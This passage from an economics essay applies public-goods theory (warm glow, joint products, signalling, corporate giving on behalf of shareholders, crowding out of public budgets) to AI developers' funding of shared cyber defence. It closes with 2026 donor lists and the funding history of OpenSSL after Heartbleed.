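The figure of 200 excludes the developers' warm glow from the benefits of defence. Including it would raise the efficient level to 215 and change who ought to pay. The three developers should then give about 72 each and the taxpayer nothing, because a developer's dollar buys the same defence as a tax dollar and also produces some warm glow.

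Economists disagree about whether to include warm glow in a measure of social welfare. Diamond (2006), in *Optimal tax treatment of private contributions for public goods*, sets out the case on each side. The argument for including it is that warm glow is among the preferences people act on, and a measure of social welfare ought to reflect those preferences.

Diamond gives further reasons against counting warm glow as a gain in welfare. People also enjoy bringing about public goods by voting or campaigning, so an analyst who counts the glow from donations but not the glow from politics will favour donations for no good reason. The feeling also depends on context. Donors might enjoy giving much less if they learned that the government had underfunded a service so that they could have the pleasure of rescuing it. Some of what looks like warm glow is relief from pressure to give, and reducing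 that pressure would help as much as more giving. Diamond also takes a philosophical objection from the economist Peter Hammond. Donors feel good largely because other people benefit, and the measure of welfare already includes those people's benefits, so adding the glow would count them twice.

There is further reason for caution with companies, because a developer's "glow" may really be a contract won from a rival. If so, the rival loses what the developer gains, and society as a whole gains only the defence. The dispute hardly affects the size of the shortfall in the example, since 22.1 is 11 percent of 200 and 10 percent of 215.

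### What a company could gain

A company has no feelings, so 5 ln g must represent an effect on people or on profits. Founders and senior managers have the most influence, and they spend mostly other people's money. If a founder owns a tenth of a developer, controls its decisions, and personally gets 5 ln g from its gifts, each dollar the company gives away costs the founder ten cents. The founder therefore gives as much as a company with a warm glow of 50 ln g would. If founders like this ran all three developers, the developers would give about 157 in total, which is most of the efficient level.

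This is perhaps the simplest way for modest feelings to lead to very large gifts. It depends on other shareholders paying nine-tenths of the cost without objecting.

Staff can also make giving cheaper. If 1,000 engineers would each accept $2,000 a year less to work for a developer that runs a defence programme, a $5 million programme costs the company only $3 million. Pride in their own employer gives engineers a good reason to accept the cut, unlike the concern for total defence in Besley and Ghatak's model, because a rival's programme cannot give them that pride.

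The remaining candidates are the shareholders' own wishes and ordinary commercial returns. Economists have modelled each separately, and the two have quite different implications.

### Gifts that also sell something

A developer that gives a water company $1 million in usage credits helps protect the households in the company's area. The developer also gains a user that learns to work with its models and may later pay for them. *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods* (Cornes and Sandler, 1984) analyses purchases like this, which produce private and public benefits together. It applies the analysis to a military alliance, where a member's arsenal provides some benefits to that member alone and others to all the allies.

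In their model, one unit of a good costs p. It gives the buyer β units of a private benefit and adds γ units to a public benefit that everyone enjoys. The buyer goes on buying until

p = β × (value of one more unit of the private benefit) + γ × (value of one more unit of the public benefit)

Both values are the buyer's own, measured in money. If β and γ both equal 1, the model has the same form as Andreoni's, though Cornes and Sandler's private benefit can be anything, including revenue.

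In the standard model, a donor gives less when others give more. Cornes and Sandler show that a donor may instead give more if the private and public benefits of giving are complements, meaning that a higher level of the public benefit makes the private one more valuable. The complementarity has to be strong, and the private benefit has to be a large part of what each unit of giving yields.

Other donors' gifts could plausibly make a developer's gift of AI credits more valuable to the developer. A developer that pays for scans of open-source code gets little recognition for finding flaws that nobody fixes. If other donors pay for maintainers' time, more of the flaws get fixed, and the scans look more useful to potential buyers. As an invented example, with all figures in millions, suppose that others spend M on maintainers, that the first developer values total defence at 10 ln(g + M) as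 before, and that its gift g also brings in sales worth √(gM). The developer's best gift is 10 when M is 10, about 10.9 when M is 20 and about 14.9 when M is 40. Without the extra sales, it would give nothing in any of these cases.

Cornes and Sandler add that if the complementarity is strong enough, free riding may even shrink as a group grows, which is the opposite of the usual prediction. (They prefer the term "easy riding", since most people who take advantage of others' contributions still contribute something.) If they are right, a new donor to open-source security would lead existing donors to give more, at least while there are still maintainers who can use the money.

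The private benefit helps less if the developer could buy it elsewhere. Morgan and Tumlinson (2019), in *Corporate Provision of Public Goods*, cite a result by the economist Matthew Kotchen about goods that bundle a private and a public benefit. If the bundle produces both benefits no more cheaply than people could buy them separately, people will buy it, but the total amount of the public good will not change. Suppose $2 of credits brings a developer $1 worth of marketing and society $1 worth of defence. The developer can then cut its advertising by $1 and its plain donations by $1, leaving its total spending, its marketing and society's defence unchanged. Credits add to defence only if they win customers more cheaply than advertising does or supply defence more cheaply than cash does. Idle computing capacity could make both true for a time.

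A developer whose return from giving comes through sales also has more reason to give to organisations that may become customers, and a volunteer who maintains a compression library is unlikely to become one. The joint-products model therefore gives more reason to expect large gifts to banks and utilities than to open-source projects, where the benefits are the most public.

### Prestige and signals

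Part of what a donor gains is prestige, which depends on other people knowing about the gift. The economist William Harbaugh modelled donors who value prestige in itself. Charities often publish gifts in bands, such as "$1 million to $5 million", without giving the exact amounts. A donor who would have given $800,000 then has a reason to increase the gift to $1 million, and one who would have given $1.3 million has a reason to reduce it to $1 million. A charity can raise more money by choosing the bands well.

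Almost none of the donors to the March grant to the Linux Foundation disclosed how much they gave, so in effect they were all in a single band. A donor seeking prestige would give only enough to be listed. Publishing each company's share would reward larger gifts, but companies that expected to look stingy might then refuse to join.

Signalling models explain giving by what observers infer from a gift. AcaWiki's *A Signaling Explanation for Charity* summarises a 1996 paper by Amihai Glazer and Kai Konrad, who argue that people often donate to show that they are wealthy. A gift can signal wealth only if people without that wealth would find it too expensive to copy.

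For example, suppose investors add 30 to the value of any developer they believe is financially strong. A strong developer loses 1 for each unit it gives, while a weak one loses 3 because it is short of cash. The weak developer would therefore give up to 10 to pass as strong. The strong one has to give slightly more than 10 to set itself apart, and still comes out almost 20 ahead. Its gift could easily exceed what it would give for the sake of defence alone. But the amount depends on how much a weaker rival would give, and would be the same whether defence needed 5 or 500.

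Usage credits are a doubtful signal of a donor's strength, and a less reliable one than cash, because their list price may far exceed their cost to the donor.

Publicity can also weaken a gift's benefit to the donor's reputation. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, who model people's concern with appearing generous, identify settings in which disclosing a good deed may backfire. When a gift brings its donor obvious attention, observers can attribute it to a wish for attention, and they learn less about the donor's character. A developer that wants a reputation for public spirit might therefore do better by not advertising its programme, provided people find out about it anyway. Bénabou and Tirole also find that competition between sponsors of good behaviour can leave society worse off.

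### Giving on behalf of shareholders

Shareholders might want a company to give even if giving wins it no customers or reputation. In 1970, the economist Milton Friedman argued that the company should not. He reasoned that a manager who spends profits on a social cause is spending the shareholders' money, and that they "could separately spend their own money on the particular action if they wished". On this view, the manager should earn as much as the law allows, pay it out to the shareholders, and let them decide whether to give and to which causes.

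Morgan and Tumlinson accept most of Friedman's premises. In their model, managers do exactly what shareholders want, gifts bring in no business, and nobody gets a warm glow from giving. They still conclude that shareholders who care about a public good should have the company give, because shareholders who give separately will free-ride on one another, while the manager's decision binds them all.

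For example, ten shareholders own a firm with profits of 100, and each shareholder's utility is private spending multiplied by total defence, as in the earlier two-donor example. If the firm pays out everything, each shareholder receives 10, gives 0.9 and keeps 9.1. Defence totals 9.1, and each shareholder's utility is about 83. If the manager instead gives 50 to defence and pays out the other 50, each shareholder has only 5 to spend, but defence is 50 and each shareholder's utility rises to 250. Morgan and Tumlinson describe such shareholders as poorer but happier. With 100 shareholders, separate gifts would total only about 1, while the manager would still give 50.

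The manager in effect applies Samuelson's condition to the owners alone, and no shareholder then wants to add a private gift. A charity could not do this because it has to persuade each donor to contribute, while a company already holds the profits before any shareholder can decline to share them.

Citizens who own no shares also benefit from the larger total, but the manager ignores them, so the total remains below the efficient level by an amount that depends on who the owners are. Morgan and Tumlinson report that institutions such as pension and mutual funds held 82 percent of the shares in America's S&P 500 companies by 2014. The people who invest through those funds also use banks and hospitals, and own parts of them. Suppose the first developer's shareholders account for a tenth of the rest of society's stake of 180 ln G. A manager who acted for them in all these roles would treat the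 developer's stake as 28 ln G instead of 10 ln G, and would give 28. If the shareholders were the whole of society, the manager would give 200.

A company can also protect the public by doing less harm in the first place, which its shareholders cannot do when they act separately. At the most profitable output, the last unit sold adds almost nothing to profit but may do real damage, so a manager who acts for shareholders who dislike the damage always produces less than that. If a firm earns a profit of 20q − q² from q units of output and each unit does 4 worth of damage, profit peaks at 100 when q is 10. Cutting q to 8 costs the firm 4 in profit and avoids 8 in damage. For an AI developer, q could stand for how widely it releases a model that is good at finding flaws. Limiting the release may protect the public for less than repairing the harm afterwards.

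Morgan and Tumlinson prove that if shareholders care enough to want any of the profits given away, the firm will choose the output that is best for society, even though its gifts remain too small. They do not take this literally, since it would leave little need for environmental regulation, and they cite carbon emissions as evidence that the real world is different. The theorem assumes that shareholders agree on what they want and can make the manager do it. It also assumes that the manager knows what each unit of output earns and what damage it does, but few developers could quantify the damage from releasing a model.

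### Would people invest in such a company?

Friedman's critics also have to explain why anyone would put money into a firm that gives part of it away. Morgan and Tumlinson imagined citizens who can buy either a bond or a share in a new company that will support a public good. The company goes ahead only if enough of them buy shares. Bondholders are then better off than shareholders, since they enjoy the same public good and keep their whole return. But Morgan and Tumlinson argued that shareholders would still be better off than if the company had never started, so each would subscribe if the outcome might depend on it. They concluded that the company has some chance of being funded in every equilibrium that is "trembling-hand perfect", meaning that the equilibrium still holds when there is a tiny chance that players make mistakes.

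*A Note on "Corporate Provision of Public Goods"* (2026) proved that this is not always true, and that in some economies the company can go unfunded even in equilibria of this kind.

In some cases, investors would stay away. Suppose four citizens each earn 10 from their investment and have the same preferences as the ten shareholders above. If there is no company, each gives 2, defence totals 8 and everyone's utility is 64. Now suppose two of them own a company, and its manager gives 10 out of profits of 20. The two bondholders see that defence already stands at 10 and give nothing, and their utility rises to 100. The shareholders are left with 5 each to spend and a utility of 50, which is less than 64, so neither would have wanted to invest. If the company needed three shareholders instead of two, it would give 15 and each shareholder's utility would be 75, so they would be glad to join.

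The company stopped its shareholders from free riding on each other, but everyone else now free rides on them. The same arithmetic applies to an existing company if outsiders would otherwise have shared the cost, so Friedman's advice can then serve its shareholders better. The public still gets more defence when the company gives, 10 instead of 8. The problem doesn't arise in Morgan and Tumlinson's basic model because outsiders there have no money to give.

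Once a company of this kind exists, a buyer who cares only about money may find it hard to take over. In a firm with ten equal shareholders, a newcomer who gets the manager to cut gifts by $1 receives ten cents in dividends, while the seller loses the benefit of a full dollar of defence. Morgan and Tumlinson show that the newcomer cannot profit at any price the seller would accept. A buyer who values the public good more than the current owner does can offer an acceptable price, so over time the shares should move towards the people who value the good most. The argument assumes that the manager adjusts to every change of owner and that everyone knows what everyone else wants. A takeover of a real AI developer would look very different, and a large buyer could acquire control in one step.

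Morgan and Tumlinson give real examples of companies paying for public benefits. One is the mining company Barrick Gold, which had to cover half the cost of cleaning up a site in the Dominican Republic, estimated at $75 million. It paid the full cost and also cleaned up land nearby, which cost its shareholders at least $37 million. That fits the model, but the company could also have done it to get permission to go on mining.

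### A developer large enough to pay alone

A dominant developer might also give a lot without generous shareholders or a warm glow. If it supplied most of the world's frontier AI, it might lose so much from a major attack that its own benefit from defending everyone would exceed the cost.

The three developers in the example would still give only 20 if they merged, so size alone is not enough. To give more, the merged company would have to bear a much larger share of the total harm, and a dominant developer might. Its customers would include a large part of the economy, so an attack that shut down banks or power grids would cut its own sales. People would also know whom to blame, whereas a company with several similar competitors can hope that the attackers used someone else's model. Courts could order the dominant developer to pay damages, and governments could close it down.

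Suppose a dominant developer is worth $1 trillion and would lose its whole business after one catastrophic attack. If spending $1 billion on defence lowers the chance of that attack by 0.2 percentage points, that spending saves the company $2 billion on average. The company should pay, even if it cares about nobody else and no other donor contributes.

How close this comes to the efficient level depends on how quickly the returns to defence diminish. In the earlier examples, a developer that bears a quarter of the harm funds a quarter of the efficient amount. If the benefit of another dollar is instead inversely proportional to the square of total spending, the same developer funds half. It stops when another dollar prevents four dollars of total harm, and when returns diminish faster, it takes less further spending to reach the efficient level, where another dollar prevents only one dollar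 of harm. The argument would be strongest for defence that is nearly complete after modest spending.

Morgan and Tumlinson's model supports the underlying principle that companies reduce harm when it falls on their own shareholders. They cite a study of American factories which found that plants run from a distance emit more toxic waste on average than others. The owners of a distant plant do not breathe its air, but an AI developer may be more like a local factory, since its staff, owners and computers depend on the same software and power grids as everyone else.

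But a company cannot lose more than it is worth, so the worse a disaster is, the smaller the share of the harm that even a dominant developer has reason to prevent. Suppose the catastrophic attack would cost other people $4 trillion on top of the developer's $1 trillion. A second project, also costing $1 billion, would lower the chance of the attack by another 0.05 percentage points. It would save $2.5 billion on average, but only $500 million of that would go to the developer, so the developer would turn it down. Making the developer liable for larger damages would not change this decision, because it could not pay them.

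## Two views of what company giving does to public action

Governments pay for much of the defence that developers leave unfunded, so the value of a gift depends partly on how governments respond to it. In the three-developer example, public money displaced a developer's gift. A developer's gift can also displace public money, or it can lead a government to spend more than it otherwise would.

### A government that cuts back when others give

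Suppose a town government wants $50,000 of cyber defence in total. If an AI developer gives $10,000, the town needs to spend only $40,000, and its protection stays at $50,000. The developer has in effect given $10,000 to the town's taxpayers.

*Does the Government Free Ride?* (Becker and Lindsay, 1994) raised this possibility. A government that behaves this way is another contributor to the public good, following the same rule as the developers in the earlier example. Officials need not be cynical to do this, because the town also has schools and roads to pay for.

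A gift of usage credits could even leave the town less safe. If officials count the credits at their list price of 10, the town still cuts its budget to 40. But if the credits protect the town only as well as 6 in cash would, it ends up with the equivalent of 46.

Majority voting can produce the figure of 50. Suppose 100 taxpayers share the cost of defence equally. The median voter, for whom as many people want more defence as want less, values total spending of T at 0.5 ln T. Another $1,000 of defence costs this voter $10 in tax and is worth $10 to them when T is 50. Candidates competing for a majority will therefore promise a total of 50, whoever pays for it.

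Samwick and Wang (2023), in *Corporate Social Responsibility and Voting over Public Goods*, found that the effect of company giving on total funding for a public good depends on whether companies give before or after the public votes on taxes. They started from Besley and Ghatak's model of customers who prefer responsible firms, added a warm glow from giving, and let the same people vote on taxes. If companies give first, voters offset the gifts completely, so total funding does not change. If voters set taxes first and expect companies to give afterwards, total funding is lower than if companies could not give.

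Voters choose less public spending because they know that raising it would reduce company giving. Suppose companies would give the town 16 if it spent nothing, and would give 20 cents less for every dollar it spends. An extra tax dollar then adds only 80 cents of defence, so the median voter chooses a total of 40, with 30 from taxes and 10 from companies. Without company giving, taxpayers would have spent 50, so each company dollar displaces two public dollars.

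The median voter is content with this because they save $200 in tax and lose protection worth about $112. A taxpayer with three times the median voter's stake saves the same $200 but loses protection worth about $335. Samwick and Wang show that a majority can prefer to keep company giving even though it lowers the total. They also find that companies give more when supplying the public good costs them less, but voters may then cut taxes by so much that the total falls further, depending on how quickly the benefits of giving and of defence tail off. A developer that can scan code at very low cost could therefore reduce public budgets by more than a less efficient one.

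These results depend on voters foreseeing how companies will respond to a tax, which is a lot to expect. Few voters have heard of wolfSSL, and fewer know who pays to test its code. The argument is more plausible for finance officials, who know which agencies have received free help and who need reasons to turn down budget requests.

### Giving to forestall a law

Company giving can also reduce public action without affecting any budget, by making a new law seem unnecessary. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) treats the public as a possible entrant into politics and companies as incumbents that want to keep it out. The companies deter the public by giving it part of what it wants, whereas a business usually deters a competitor by making entry less profitable.

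Suppose a law that required developers to fund defence would be worth $30 million to the public and cost the developers $25 million. The public could get it passed with a $12 million campaign, so it would campaign and come out $18 million ahead. If the developers first voluntarily provide defence worth $18 million to the public, the law would add only another $12 million. That is no more than the campaign would cost, so the public would have no reason to campaign. If the voluntary programme costs the developers $15 million, they spend $10 million less than they would have under the law.

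The public is as well off as if it had campaigned for the law, because it has avoided the cost of campaigning, but it has 18 of protection instead of 30. If campaigning cost 25 instead of 12, the developers would need to provide only 5. How much they provide therefore depends on how easily the public can organise. A scattered public with a complicated grievance would get very little, and most people who depend on shared software are in that position.

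To head off a law, the companies also have to act together, since one firm's programme would not remove the case for a law that covers all of them. In experiments described in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, modest environmental programmes discouraged voters, activists and officials from seeking stricter rules, most strongly when a whole industry joined.

### Voters who undo what shareholders want

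In Morgan and Tumlinson's model, shareholders could raise the supply of a public good by having their company give. *Voting on Public Goods* (Döttling, Levit and colleagues, 2024) added voters who can respond. In this model, citizens first elect a government that sets a subsidy for each unit of a public good that firms produce. The firms then decide how much to produce, either to maximise profit or to follow a shareholder vote. People vote in both, with one vote each in the election but one per share in the company.

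Suppose the median citizen wants every firm to supply 10 units, and each dollar of subsidy per unit leads a firm to supply one more unit. If firms care only about profit, voters choose a subsidy of $10 per unit. If shareholders would have each firm supply 4 units without any subsidy, voters cut the subsidy to $6 and supply stays at 10 units. If shareholders want 14 units, voters replace the subsidy with a tax of $4 per unit, and supply is again 10. Döttling and colleagues conclude that when policy works this well, whether firms listen to their shareholders affects neither supply nor anyone's welfare.

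Real subsidies also lead to waste. In the last two columns below, for every four units of the public good that the subsidy brings about, a firm does one unit of worthless work to collect the subsidy.

| Supply shareholders want without a subsidy | Subsidy, precise policy | Supply | Subsidy, wasteful policy | Supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 10 | 4.8 | 8.8 |
| 14 | −4 | 10 | −3.2 | 10.8 |
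| 25 | −15 | 10 | −12 | 13 |

When policy is wasteful, shareholders can raise supply. In the second row they also reduce the waste, because voters need a smaller subsidy. A fall in public support can therefore be a sensible division of labour, with companies doing what the subsidy did wastefully. In the last two rows, voters spend effort holding back firms that supply more than voters want. Döttling and colleagues compare this to the American backlash against investing on environmental and social grounds, in which 22 states have adopted some form of law against the practice. Once shareholders want more than twice what the median citizen wants, as they do in the last row, that citizen would be better off with firms that cared only about profit.

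The complete offset also requires a policy that does not redistribute money. Taxpayers who own no shares in the subsidised companies help to fund the subsidies, so they may want lower ones whatever they think of the public good.

Döttling and colleagues wrote mainly about public goods that firms produce in the course of their own business. Their model therefore applies better to the care a developer takes in testing and releasing its AI systems than to a cash grant to the Linux Foundation. Voters in the model also respond by changing subsidies to firms, not the budgets of public agencies.

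### Who chooses what to protect

When public spending falls and company giving rises, donors decide more of what society protects. Critics can object to this even if total funding stays the same. A developer may favour code libraries that its own products use, or banks that may become customers, while voters might have put rural hospitals first. Voters can't remove a company's board for choosing badly, as they can a minister. Döttling and colleagues call this the representation problem, in which voting by shares favours the preferences of the wealthy.

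But wealth also gives large shareholders a reason to be careful, because they bear more of the cost of what they vote for. That restraint weakens when some shares carry extra votes, since founders can then control a company while owning only a small part of it. The same arrangement made founders so generous in the warm-glow example.

The democratic objection is hard to reconcile with the claim that governments offset gifts completely. Suppose voters want 30 spent on water systems and 20 on shared software, and a developer gives 10 to software. A government that offsets the gift spends 10 on software and 30 on water, so the total and the mix are what voters wanted. The developer changes the mix only if it gives more than the 20 that voters wanted for software, or if the government fails to adjust. Donors therefore have more control over priorities when their gifts displace less public money.

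Voters' choices are not a perfect standard either. If 40 of the town's 100 taxpayers have three times the median voter's stake, the efficient total is 90, but the election still produces 50. Samwick and Wang show that public funding alone falls short whenever the average stake exceeds the median one. A donor who pushed the total above 50 would overrule the majority but also move the town closer to the efficient level.

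### Gifts that get a project started

Company money is most likely to draw in public money when a worthwhile project has no public funding yet. *The informational value of sequential fundraising* (Vesterlund, 2002) describes a 1998 result by Andreoni. If a public good has a fixed start-up cost, donors can get stuck giving nothing, since a small contribution buys nothing unless others contribute too. A fundraiser who secures large early gifts can rule out that outcome.

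The donors in this theory are private, but governments can also get stuck paying nothing. Suppose a centre that repairs shared software costs 30 to open, and each of three states would gain 18 from it. If each paid 10, all three would come out ahead. But if two pay nothing, the third would have to spend 30 to gain 18, so it pays nothing either. Now suppose a developer gives 13. The remaining cost is 17, which is less than the 18 each state would gain, so any one of them would pay it alone if the others did not. The centre opens, and the gift of 13 has led to 17 of public spending.

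If the states had already agreed to pay 10 each, the same gift would have saved them 13 and added nothing. So whether start-up money crowds public money in or out depends on whether the project would have gone ahead anyway. The centre also has running costs once it opens, and a donor that promises to cover them indefinitely gives the states a reason not to contribute.

### Gifts that show a project works

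Officials may also hold back because they can't tell whether a project works. In Vesterlund's model, one donor can pay to find out, and the fundraiser then announces that donor's gift to a second donor. The second donor can't see what the first one found but can learn from the size of the gift.

Suppose a developer and a state each have 45 to divide between their own spending and a new system for repairing software flaws, which has an even chance of working. Each party's utility is the square root of what it spends on itself plus, if the system works, the square root of the total the two give to it. Each gives 5 if neither knows whether the system works, and 15 if both know that it does.

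Now suppose only the developer can inspect the system, at a small cost. If the system is useless, the developer gives nothing. If it works, a gift of 15 would not convince the state, because a developer that had skipped the inspection would also give 15 to bring the state in. If we ignore the inspection cost and assume that the state gives nothing after a smaller gift, the developer has to give about 24.2 before bluffing stops being worthwhile. The state then gives 10.4. The total is 34.6, more than the 30 they would have given if both had known from the start that the system works. Vesterlund also finds in her model that an announced first gift can both reveal a project's quality and reduce free riding.

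The state has raised its contribution from 5 to 10.4, but it would have given 15 if it could have judged the system for itself. A gift of this kind draws in public money only while officials are unsure about the system. AI developers probably know more than most agencies about what their models can find and repair, so officials could learn from such a gift.

The signal works only if the donor would lose by funding something useless. Credits are again less convincing than cash, this time because a developer that gives them may gain a customer even if the project fails. They are even less convincing if the project requires the state to use the developer's own product.

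Going first can also let a donor pay less. Vesterlund cites a result by the economist Hal Varian in which the first donor can commit to giving only once. If everyone in the example knew that the system worked, the developer would announce a gift of zero and leave the state to give 22.5, so the total would fall from 30 to 22.5. Public spending would rise by half, but only because the developer had shifted its share of the cost to taxpayers. Vesterlund points out that such a commitment is hard to keep, since a fundraiser would accept a second gift. If the first donor can give again, the total returns to 30.

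### Speed and complementary skills

Private money can also arrive sooner. Governments usually set budgets a year at a time, while a company can approve a grant between budgets. Suppose software flaws cost the public $2 million a month, a repair team would stop those losses for $500,000 a month, and public money cannot reach the team for a year. A $6 million gift would prevent $24 million in losses during that year without displacing any public money, because none would be available. The team would also be in place when the next budget is drawn up, which makes it easier for a government to take over the funding. But the officials who decide that budget might see the problem as less urgent because it is under control.

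Another argument is that a developer's gift can make public spending more valuable instead of replacing it, because the two sides supply different things. *Public-private partnerships for the provision of public goods* (Besley and Ghatak, 2017) starts from the observation that a typical public good needs several inputs, which different parties are better placed to provide. A developer has models that can find flaws, while a public agency has legal authority, local knowledge and staff who can shut down a pump before they update its software. If repairing a flaw costs $1,000 in staff time and is worth $3,000 to the public, an agency with no reports of flaws has no reason to pay for repairs, but an agency with 100 good reports has reason to spend $100,000.

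Partnerships also create a hold-up problem: once one side has made an investment that is useful only within the partnership, the other can demand better terms. Suppose an agency would have to spend 14 to adapt its systems to a developer's model and would gain 25 from using it. The agency can't recover the 14 afterwards, so the developer could charge it for access. If the agency expects to keep only half of the 25, it will refuse to start, even though the project is worth more than it costs. A contract could prevent this only if it covered everything that mattered, which is difficult for a technology that changes every few months. Besley and Ghatak conclude that hold-up problems discourage arrangements in which one party owns a project and another manages it.

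In an earlier paper, *Government versus Private Ownership of Public Goods*, Besley and Ghatak argue that when contracts are incomplete, the party that values the benefits more should own the result, even if the other party makes the main investment. This would usually favour city ownership of a system that protects the city's water supply, even if a developer had built most of the system.

Partnerships can also lower public spending. *Public-Private Partnership for the Provision of Public Goods*, an earlier version of their work on partnerships, allows for the possibility that voters elect a less caring government because private providers are present.

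### The order of events and the budget lines

If a gift displaces public money, it should reduce public spending on the thing it pays for. After a developer gives a state free code scanning, the state's budget for code scanning should fall, or grow more slowly than planned, while its budget for road repairs should not change. If the state cuts every department by the same percentage, the gift is an unlikely cause. When the gift ends, a government that wants to keep total spending on code scanning fixed should start paying again.

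If a gift draws in public money, the project should have had little or no public funding beforehand, and a new or larger public budget line should follow the gift and outlast it. The effect should be strongest where a start-up cost had blocked the project or where officials had been unsure it would work.

A gift that covers one budget line may also raise public spending on another. Suppose a water authority receives free scanning, then spends 4 less on security software and 6 more on technicians to fix the problems the scans find. Someone looking only at the software budget would conclude that the gift displaced public money, but the authority's total security spending has risen by 2.

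The order of events can mislead when governments act on the expectation that companies will give. In Samwick and Wang's main case, voters choose lower taxes before companies give, so the cut comes first. But the cut also comes first when a company rescues a programme a government abandoned for other reasons. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to know whether the people who made the cut expected the gift. Budget papers, hearings and officials' messages may show this, but spending totals cannot.

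Giving that forestalls a law may have no visible effect on any budget. It should increase when a law becomes more likely, involve most of the companies that the law would cover, and shrink once the threat has passed. Start-up and emergency gifts should instead depend on what the project needs, regardless of what legislators are doing.

All of these tests require an estimate of what the government would have spent without the gift. If an agency's public funding rises from 50 to 55 after a gift of 10, while funding for similar agencies that received nothing rises from 50 to 65, the gift probably displaced 10 of public money. The first agency's figures alone would suggest crowding in.

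## Do AI developers free-ride on one another?

In the three-developer example, the developer with the largest stake paid for all the defence and the other two paid nothing. If real developers behave this way, some large companies should be missing from donor lists, and those that do give should give less when their rivals give more.

### Who paid in March 2026

The March grant to the Linux Foundation was in cash, went into a pooled fund and pays mostly for work that anyone can use, so it is a good place to look for missing donors. The Linux Foundation lists seven donors, which belong to five corporate groups: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. At least five other large companies that develop AI or depend on it are not on the list: Apple, IBM, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models.

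Apple, Meta and Nvidia are among the most profitable companies in the world, so lack of money doesn't explain these absences. But a company missing from one list may be paying for shared defence elsewhere.

IBM and Nvidia began to do so three months later. On 25 June the Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites, a joint effort to repair flaws in critical open-source software before attackers can exploit them. It has a shared response team and a single process for reporting flaws, and it will take over important code that no longer has an active maintainer. The founding members include IBM, Nvidia, all five corporate groups behind the March grant, and some large users of open-source code, such as JPMorganChase and Vodafone. They promise engineers, expertise and money, but the announcement gives no amounts. Alpha-Omega, which manages part of the March grant, is providing the seed funding.

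Nvidia also started its own group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, on 27 July. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* lists more than 100 partners, including Amazon, IBM, Microsoft and SpaceXAI, and describes contributions in kind but mentions no cash sum. Nvidia is giving open models, data and a research framework that makes the behaviour of AI agents easier to test and audit. Microsoft is contributing a system of agents that search for exploitable bugs, and SpaceXAI has published the code of its coding agent.

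These contributions are public goods, like a patched library, but they are hard to count as new giving. Some, such as Hewlett Packard Enterprise's work on a standard for verifying the identity of software services, began years before the alliance. Nvidia also sells the chips that open models run on, and it used its announcement to ask governments not to impose blanket restrictions on such models. It therefore stands to gain privately from the alliance as well as contribute through it.

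StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* pointed out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing from the alliance at its launch. If Nvidia's absence from the March list made it a free rider, their absence from the July list would make these three free riders too. A simpler explanation is that the companies disagree about what to fund. The three developers keep their strongest models closed, while Nvidia argues that defenders need open ones.

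Most spending on shared software may not appear on any list of donors. In 2022 the Open Source Security Foundation informally asked its members what they already spent on securing open-source software. *10-Point Open Source and Software Supply Chain Security Mobilization Plan Released* lists a total of more than $110 million and nearly 100 full-time staff. The dollar figure is almost nine times the March grant. It may be too high, since companies had no reason to understate their efforts in an informal poll, but even half of it would be far more than the pooled money.

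### The AI Safety Fund

A second list of supporters comes from the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that AI companies support. Its AI Safety Fund pays outside researchers to study the risks of advanced AI, including biological and cyber risks, so its work partly overlaps with societal defence. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes a $12 million fund and a board with members from six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fund's listed supporters include only four companies, and neither Amazon nor Meta is one of them. The other supporters are three foundations (Patrick J. McGovern, David and Lucile Packard, and Schmidt Sciences) and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

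Amazon and Meta have a partial excuse for their absence, because they joined the Forum in May 2024, after the fund started in October 2023. They could have added money later, but the Forum credits only its founding members.

The first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and the second, in late 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11. That leaves at most about $2.8 million, before running costs. The Frontier Model Forum chose the second group from over 100 proposals, so a lack of applicants did not limit the fund. The Meridian Institute, which first ran the fund, announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page now says the remaining money will go to narrowly scoped research projects, and it mentions no new contributions.

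| Company | March grant | Akrites | Open Secure AI Alliance | AI Safety Fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Anthropic | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Google | yes | yes | no | yes |
| OpenAI | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Amazon | yes | yes | yes | no |
| IBM | no | yes | yes | no |
| Nvidia | no | yes | yes | no |
| SpaceXAI | no | no | yes | no |
| Apple | no | no | no | no |
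| Meta | no | no | no | no |

Apple and Meta are on none of the four lists. Apple is a partner in Project Glasswing, but mainly as a user of Anthropic's model. Fixing flaws in its own products makes Apple's customers safer, but Apple would have good reason to do that anyway.

Meta comes closest to being a free rider. It develops AI models, relies heavily on open-source software and belongs to the Forum. But it has paid into shared funds before. Linux Foundation's *Open Source Security Foundation Raises $10 Million in New Commitments* (2021) lists Meta among the contributors. Since 2023 Meta has also published Purple Llama, a set of tools for testing and securing AI systems that other developers can use for free. A free rider holds back because others are paying, and nobody outside Meta can say whether it would have joined the March grant if fewer rivals had.

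### What happened after Heartbleed

An earlier scare shows how company funding for shared software rises and falls. OpenSSL is a free library that encrypts traffic between browsers and websites. In early 2014, the server software behind about two-thirds of active websites used it. Steve Marquess, who managed the project's finances, wrote in April 2014 that OpenSSL typically received about $2,000 a year in donations. Contract work brought in more, but never over $1 million a year. The project had one full-time developer.

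On 7 April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. Over the following week, roughly 200 people donated about $9,000 in total. Before the end of the month, the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative, and about a dozen firms each promised at least $100,000 a year for three years, or close to $4 million in all. Amazon, Facebook (now Meta), Google, IBM, Intel and Microsoft were among them. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and supported other neglected projects.

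Free riding is a poor explanation for OpenSSL's lack of funding before Heartbleed. A second developer would have cost a company like Google or Amazon very little compared with the damage from an OpenSSL failure. In the standard model, the company with the most at stake would have paid for that developer by itself. Probably few executives knew how little money the project had. Google also contributed through its engineers, one of whom was among those who found the flaw.

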